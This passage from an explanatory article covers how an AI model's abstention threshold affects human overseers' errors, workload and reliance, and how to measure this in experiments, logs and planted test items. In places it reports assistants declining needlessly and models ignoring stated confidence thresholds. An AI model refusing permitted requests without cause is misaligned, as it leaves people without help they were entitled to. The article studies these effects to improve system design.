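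The designer can calculate in advance how much human behaviour can change before the policy stops reducing errors. Declining the hard requests reduces errors by 13.5. Each percentage-point drop in acceptance adds about 0.6 errors, and each percentage-point rise in people's error rate on declined requests adds 1.5. If nothing else changed, the benefit would therefore disappear if acceptance fell to about 68%, or if people got 44% of the declined requests wrong.

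Experiments don't show that changes this large are likely. The biggest fall in acceptance in the financial experiment was 5.3 points, among people who didn't see themselves as experts. In the clinical experiment, treatment accuracy on the declined predictions was 7 points lower than before any AI. Together, changes of that size would add 13.7 errors (3.2 + 10.5), just enough to cancel the benefit. But neither change was statistically significant, and the two experiments had little in common. In the wildlife experiment, the message that the AI had abstained made people 3.5 points more accurate, which would prevent about five more errors here. A designer therefore can't even assume the direction of the effect.

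The example also assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose they accept 95% of the right answers to hard requests but 60% of the wrong ones, and still err 35% of the time when they decide alone. Answering the hard requests then produces about 51 errors, slightly fewer than declining them would. An overseer who can check answers against a reliable source may therefore need the assistant to decline less often than one who can't.

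### What people see in the declined cases

The threshold also determines which cases people see, and the mix of cases can affect how well they judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this with 226 people, who each sorted 150 galaxy pictures handed over by an AI into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Half of the galaxies were smooth for one group, while 90% were of one type for the other two groups. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

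| Share of galaxies that were smooth | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worse on whichever type made up most of their pictures. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two uneven groups, people who switched to the other answer were more often wrong when the switch came after a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers don't treat it as settled.

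Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones. In the worked example, a ten-point drop on the hard requests would add 15 errors, more than declining those requests would prevent. But the difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis, so the effect on each type of galaxy is better established than the effect on overall accuracy.

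Uneven mixes are likely in practice, because an AI is often least sure about the kinds of cases it has rarely seen. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up 3.21% of the training images. When three standard methods handed over about 10% of all the images, they handed over 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

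### Limits on reviewers' time

In the worked example, people decide 100 requests by hand if the assistant answers everything, because they reject 10% of its answers. If the assistant declines the hard requests, they decide 235 by hand: the 150 declined ones and 85 whose answers they reject. The extra 135 decisions prevent 13.5 errors, or one for every ten decisions. Declining is therefore worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than the effort of ten manual decisions.

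A fall in acceptance also creates a lot of work. At 70% acceptance, people decide 405 requests by hand, even though the assistant still declines only 150. An employer who bases staffing on the abstention rate alone would not plan for the other 255.

If staff can decide only 200 requests by hand, the assistant can decline about 111 of the hard ones, which saves 10 errors instead of 13.5. It should first decline the requests where people outperform it most. These are not always the ones it is least sure about, since people may do no better on those. Compare Confidence, one of the methods Pesenti and colleagues tested, does this by estimating both the model's chance of error and the person's.

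The main argument for a limit is that overworked people make more mistakes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly judged healthy) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50, though a single case proves little.

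Zhang and colleagues designed a system that accounts for tiredness. It assumes that people improve slightly as they warm up and then get worse with each further case, for instance rising from 90% accuracy to nearly 100% and then falling towards 70%. The system counts the cases it has handed to the person and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit. In simulations, it made more accurate decisions than methods that assumed constant human accuracy. Mou and colleagues' system estimates how well a person is doing from their recent results, so it doesn't need to assume a particular pattern of tiredness. It also did better in simulations than a method that ignored time.

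Neither team tested its system on people at work. Zhang and colleagues also assume that only the cases handed over tire people, but checking every answer tires an overseer too. If the assistant answers more late in the day to spare a tired overseer, that person has more answers to check just when they are worst at it. A strict quota also forces the assistant to answer some requests it should decline on a day with many hard ones, and may lead it to decline some for no reason on an easy day. An upper limit avoids the needless declines, but the assistant still has to answer some requests it should decline on hard days.

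### Missed cases and false positives

When one kind of error is much worse than another, each kind needs its own penalty. Suppose an assistant judges whether a patient has a disease and estimates the probability as *q*. The penalty is 20 for a missed case, 2 for a false positive and 1 for declining to answer.

If the assistant says "no", the expected loss is 20 × *q*, which is no more than the loss from declining when *q* is 5% or less. If it says "yes", the expected loss is 2 × (1 − *q*), which is no more than the loss from declining when *q* is 50% or more. The assistant should therefore say "no" up to 5%, decline between 5% and 50%, and say "yes" from 50% upwards. Because it has to be 95% sure to say "no" but only 50% sure to say "yes", a single threshold for both answers would either miss too many cases or decline too many probable ones.

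People's reactions can change these limits a great deal. Suppose a decline makes people miss an extra 11% of the real cases, about as much as missed treatments rose among the clinicians. The expected loss from a decline then becomes 1 + 0.11 × 20 × *q*, or 1 + 2.2 × *q*, and the range in which the assistant should decline shrinks from 5–50% to about 6–24%. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the assistant should now say "yes" and risk a false positive rather than decline and risk a miss. This is only an illustration, because the clinicians' errors may not have had the same cause in every case.

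The practical argument against separate thresholds is that somebody has to put a number on each kind of harm. The assistant's estimate of *q* also has to be accurate, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice. It describes a method that doesn't need them, which tests many pairs of thresholds on past cases and chooses the pair with the lowest total cost. Another method does this while keeping the decline rate below a set limit. Both need past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for rare diseases. They also suit yes-or-no judgements better than written answers, which can be wrong in many ways at once.

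Separate thresholds also affect what a decline means. In the first version of the example, an overseer can infer from a decline that the patient's chance of having the disease is between 5% and 50%. The patient probably doesn't have it, but if the disease is rare, their risk may be far higher than usual. If the message doesn't explain this, people may read the decline as reassurance.

### Thresholds that differ by user

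The rule for declining depends on the person's error rate, so the best threshold depends on who is asking. The table uses the same assistant as the worked example but varies the person's skill.

| | Person's error rate on medium requests | Person's error rate on hard requests | Best abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Average employee | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Experienced employee | 10% | 20% | 40% |

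The assistant should decline most often for the most skilled people, because they have the most to add. In the financial experiment, the effect of abstention on people's acceptance of advice depended on how expert they thought they were, which is a second reason to vary the threshold. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, which reports the experiment, concludes that designers must adjust abstention to a system's users. But an employer who set thresholds by asking people to rate their own skill could leave hard cases to confident people who are bad at them.

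The calculation recommends giving a new employee every answer to the hard requests, although 45% of them are wrong, only because the new employee would do even worse alone. This is uncomfortable, since the least reliable answers go to the people least able to judge them. If requests the assistant declines go to an experienced colleague instead, the relevant error rate is the colleague's 20%, and declining becomes the better choice for everyone. The designer should therefore use the error rate of whoever will decide the request if the assistant declines.

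Setting a threshold for each individual also requires a lot of data. If someone gets 40 of 50 checked decisions right (80%), their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. In the worked example, that range is wide enough to change which requests the assistant should decline. Mou and colleagues note that a system can observe a person's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. It would therefore have little information about how accurately they handle easier requests.

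Individual thresholds could also give staff a reason to perform badly, since the assistant would decline fewer requests from people who make more mistakes. Two colleagues who ask the same question might get different responses, which could make the assistant look faulty. Thresholds for a few broad roles, based on pooled results, would avoid most of these problems while still separating new staff from specialists.

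### Whether an assistant follows its threshold

The easiest way to set a threshold for a language model is to state it in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalizing errors. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered, because they were overconfident and kept answering questions they often got wrong.

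Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response in smaller open-weight models. The main test used 12 versions of four models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some prompts told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

| Average abstention rate | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
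|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points with the line and −5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. Adding the line had a far larger effect than changing the threshold, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% level. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following its threshold. With the line present, abstention also hardly changed in eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, moving by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

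Other models do respond to a stated threshold, though not accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose. But it gave too little weight to its own confidence, so an extra percentage point of confidence offset a threshold increase of only about 0.66 points. According to Moon, the same research found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Newer models may do better, but the model's name and the wording of the instructions are not enough to predict how often it will abstain.

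A designer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon adjusted these judgements to match how often the answers were right, then used a simple program to withhold any answer below the threshold.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were right |
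|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

This gives the designer control over coverage, because a higher threshold can never increase the number of answers, but less control over accuracy. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and used it on a set about less familiar topics, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by never answering. Anyone using this method therefore needs checked examples of their own users' requests.

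Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to more than 93%. A harmless-looking edit to an assistant's instructions could similarly undo its threshold.

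Declines are easy to undercount. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, models openly declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of their replies. In another 7.7%, they gave no answer but didn't say so at the start. A program that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would have missed more than a third of the declines overall, and nearly all of them for three of the four model families.

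## Testing reliance before and after release

An experiment before release can show whether, at the chosen abstention rate, people reject good answers or misread the assistant's declines. After release, logs and planted test items can show whether people's behaviour is changing.

### Measures of reliance

In most experiments on reliance, people first decide alone, then see the AI's answer and keep or change their decision. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed the AI's correct answer or already knew it.

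*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the first decision to define two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to a right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI gives a wrong one.

Suppose people handle 1,000 yes-or-no requests with an assistant that answers 750 of them and declines 250. The figures are invented.

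| Assistant's answer | Person's first decision | Requests | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 540 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None (declined) | – | 250 | 150 |

A group without AI decides the same 250 declined requests and gets 65% right. The main measures are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
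|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | Final decisions that match a right answer / right answers shown | 630/690 = 91% | Whether people already had the right answer |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Final decisions that match a wrong answer / wrong answers shown | 48/60 = 80% | Whether people would have made the same mistake alone |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the assistant right | 90/150 = 60% | Cases where both agreed from the start |
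| Relative self-reliance | Right decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the assistant wrong | 12/30 = 40% | Cases where both agreed from the start |
| Accuracy on declined items | Right decisions / declined items, compared with people without AI | 150/250 = 60%, against 65% | Whether people misread the decline or made less effort |
| Time per item | Total time / items, with answered and declined items counted separately | For example, 30 and 120 seconds | Whether people spent the time checking |

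The 91% overstates how often people accept corrections, because in 540 of those 630 cases the person had already chosen the right answer. When people needed correcting, they accepted the correction only 60% of the time. The difference can be larger in practice. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who got the AI's advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Their accuracy was 56% before the advice and 54% after it.

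Raees and Papangelis point out that some common measures ignore whether the AI was right. One is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the example it is 108/180, or 60%, and it counts 18 harmful switches alongside 90 useful ones.

Another measure in the review can make abstention look better than it is. It defines over-reliance as harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 18/180, or 10%. If the assistant abstained on half of its wrong answers, this figure would fall to about 5% (9/165), even if people were just as easy to mislead. Relative self-reliance would stay at 40%.

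Relative self-reliance is hard to estimate precisely for a good assistant, because there are few wrong answers to calculate it from. With only 30 cases, a result of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 25% to 58%. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, although the AI was normally right 86% of the time. This gives more data on errors, but people who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in real use.

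The review lists no measure for items the assistant declines, so a tester has to add one. It notes that most studies measure single interactions, recruit people without relevant expertise and use tasks with one right answer. A written summary can be partly right, so it is hard to define what counts as accepting one. A tester could put one known error into each summary and record whether the overseer corrects it.

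Questionnaires are a useful addition to measuring people's behavior but a poor substitute for it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Asking for ratings seems to have little effect on reliance itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of cases when they also had to rate their trust in it, and in 49.9% when they didn't.

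### An experiment that varies the abstention rate

The missing experiment would randomly assign overseers to assistants that abstain on 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of requests. At each rate above zero, the assistant would abstain on the requests it is most likely to get wrong for one group and at random for another. An eighth group would work without AI.

Having the assistant abstain at random separates the effect of declining from the effect of better answers. If the assistant in the first example abstained on 25 of its 100 requests at random, about 80% of its remaining answers would be right, the same as if it never abstained, so any change in acceptance must come from the declines. Comparing its users with users of an assistant that abstains where it is likely to be wrong shows how much the targeting matters. Wolczynski and colleagues made their AI abstain at random for a similar reason. If the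 assistant abstained on 50 of the 100 requests, it would decline 30 needlessly even with perfect targeting, because only 20 of its answers would have been wrong.

Acceptance also depends on which answers people see, and an assistant that abstains on hard requests shows them answers to easier ones. All seven groups with AI therefore need some identical test items with identical answers, both right and wrong, so that researchers can compare acceptance on those items alone. The instructions in the financial experiment praised selective advice, so all groups should also read the same neutral description of the assistant, such as "it sometimes gives no answer".

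The comparison group without AI must be separate from the start. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people, in which those who lost access to an AI after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. A baseline taken from regular users with the assistant switched off would probably be too low, which would make refusals look less harmful than they are.

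The experiment should last several weeks, because people may get used to declines or lose patience with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study of this length on another question. It assigned 1,400 adults to one of three kinds of AI or to no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the start and end, but in this experiment the no-AI group would need to do all the same work as the other groups.

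Testing people at intervals without the assistant would show whether they are losing skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested people before, during and after AI use at weeks 0, 2 and 4, though its final sample was only 67 people. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that measures of trust and reliance can miss a loss of independent reasoning. An overseer could keep accepting the assistant's correct answers while getting steadily worse at the cases it declines.

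*Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares the main ways to study people's use of AI over time. Randomised experiments can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks and are less realistic than field studies. Field studies don't establish causes, and simulated users can come to behave less like real people. An employer can combine some strengths of experiments and field studies by randomly assigning staff to assistants that decline to answer at different rates during normal work.

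The staff should include both novices and experienced overseers. Researchers should test their skill and also ask them to rate it themselves, because self-rated skill, but not actual accuracy, predicted people's reactions in the financial experiment. They should then spread each level of expertise evenly across the groups.

### How many people the experiment needs

The number depends on the smallest fall in acceptance that would matter. In the financial experiment, acceptance among people who didn't see themselves as experts was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after abstentions. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent observations in each group is:

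*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square of their sum is 7.84, so each group needs 7.84 × 0.4125 / 0.00281, or about 1,150 observations.

If each person contributes several answers, the study needs more observations, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Researchers multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the share of the variation that lies between people. Nobody has published *r* for acceptance after abstentions. One stand-in is 0.207, the value Biswas and Lin (2026) report in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* for how much conversations with AI differ in how often users question its answers.

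| Answers per person | Observations per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 2 | about 1,390 | 694 |
| 20 | about 5,670 | 284 |
| 100 | about 24,720 | 247 |

Going from 20 answers per person to 100 only slightly reduces the number of people needed, and with this value of *r*, no number of answers would reduce the required group size below about 238 people. With 20 answers per person, eight groups need about 2,300 people in total. An employer who only wants to compare the current rate with a proposed one needs about 570.

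Researchers need to recruit more people than they plan to analyze. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people for a 15-minute session and kept 455 after excluding those who failed attention, comprehension or bot checks. At that rate, getting 284 usable participants would require about 375 recruits. In a study lasting several weeks, some people may also leave because the assistant declines too often. Researchers should treat these departures as an outcome, because analyzing only those who stayed would leave out the most dissatisfied users.

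A small study can be enough to rule out a large fall in acceptance. In the earlier worked example, declining the hard requests stopped reducing errors only when acceptance fell from 90% to about 68%. About 50 independent observations per group would detect a fall that large. But a small study that finds no difference can't rule out a modest one. Even with 1,150 observations per group, a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true fall of almost 4 percentage points.

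Comparing each of the six abstaining groups with the 0% group also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. Researchers should choose the main comparison before they see the results, or use a stricter significance level and recruit more people.

### What logs can show

After release, the operator should record every decline with its cause, since abstentions, refusals and technical failures need different remedies. It should also keep the withheld drafts. For each request, useful signals include:

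- whether the user rephrased it after a decline
- whether the user overrode the assistant's answer or pressed "answer anyway"
- whether the user skipped a check, for example by accepting an answer without opening its source
- whether the user abandoned the task, and whether they came back to the assistant that week

Each of these can mean more than one thing. For example, Karnatak and colleagues designed AVA to encourage rephrasing. If rephrasing usually leads to a right answer, the original wording may have been unclear or the assistant may have declined needlessly. But users who keep rephrasing until the assistant gives a wrong answer are getting around its threshold for declining.

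Biswas and Lin used chat logs to measure how often users check or challenge what an AI tells them. They collected 489,283 AI responses, each with the user's next message, from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model sorted the users' messages. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" meant disputing the answer, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. In the 368,644 cases where the user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

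When a response included a refusal, the ratio of users checking it to accepting it was 1.83 times as high as when it didn't, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.09 times as high. When a response expressed uncertainty, these ratios were only 1.10 and 1.04 times as high. Among people looking for information, refusals were more strongly associated with challenging (2.93) than with checking (1.83). Logs can therefore show that users push back more often after a decline, but these comparisons don't prove that the decline was the reason.

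The same logs provide little evidence of whether anyone verified an answer. They don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up the answer and then carried on counts as "accepting". Biswas and Lin also had to leave out responses that nobody replied to, so the data would miss a user who gave up after a decline and went to another tool.

The analysis of refusals also probably left out most complete declines, because a bare "I can't answer that" usually contains no claim to check. It included only 2,159 responses with refusal language, and the detector didn't separate abstentions from refusals. In a manual check of about 20 responses the detector flagged, 75% of the flags were correct.

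Averages can also hide a few very sceptical conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70% of those exchanges. An operator should report results by user as well as by request, so a few people don't determine the overall figure.

A workplace assistant can record data missing from these public logs, such as source clicks and final decisions. It still can't record whether a user phoned a colleague or read a source they opened.

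### Planting items with known answers

Real requests often have no confirmed answer until much later, if ever, so an operator can mix in test questions that experts have already answered. The assistant is set to answer some correctly, give plausible wrong answers to others, and decline the rest. The right answer should be "yes" for half of the declined questions and "no" for the other half, so that any tendency of users to favour one answer is easy to see.

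Planted errors must never affect a real customer or patient, so the software has to intercept the decision before anyone acts on it and then tell the overseer that the item was a test. Staff should know that test items exist but not which ones they are. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so the results could look somewhat better than their everyday performance. The items also have to look ordinary, since a claim from a customer who appears in no other system would reveal the test.

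The planted errors can be rare. If one request in 200 is a planted wrong answer, ten claims handlers who each process 50 requests an hour will together see 100 planted errors in a 40-hour week. If they accept 60, the true acceptance rate is probably between 50% and 69%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to detect a change of a few points from one week to the next.

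| Pattern | Likely problem | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| People accept more planted wrong answers and open fewer sources | Automation bias | The newer planted errors are harder to spot |
| People reject more planted right answers, send the assistant fewer suitable tasks and return less often after declines | Disuse | The work has changed, or a better tool has arrived |
| On planted declines, people choose "no" much more than half the time, or do worse than people without AI | Misread declines | People lean towards "no" on these items even without AI |

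To rule out such explanations, the operator can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old abstention rate. If both groups start accepting more planted errors, the new rate probably isn't the cause.

When people misread declines, the operator should change the message first, because changing the threshold wouldn't correct the misunderstanding. If the problem is disuse, the operator should check the withheld drafts. If most of them were right, lowering the threshold would remove many needless declines, but if most were wrong, it would expose users to more errors. Automation bias is harder to fix by changing the threshold. Raising it removes some wrong answers but may also make the rest look more carefully vetted, so the operator should test the change on a random group of users before giving it to everyone.
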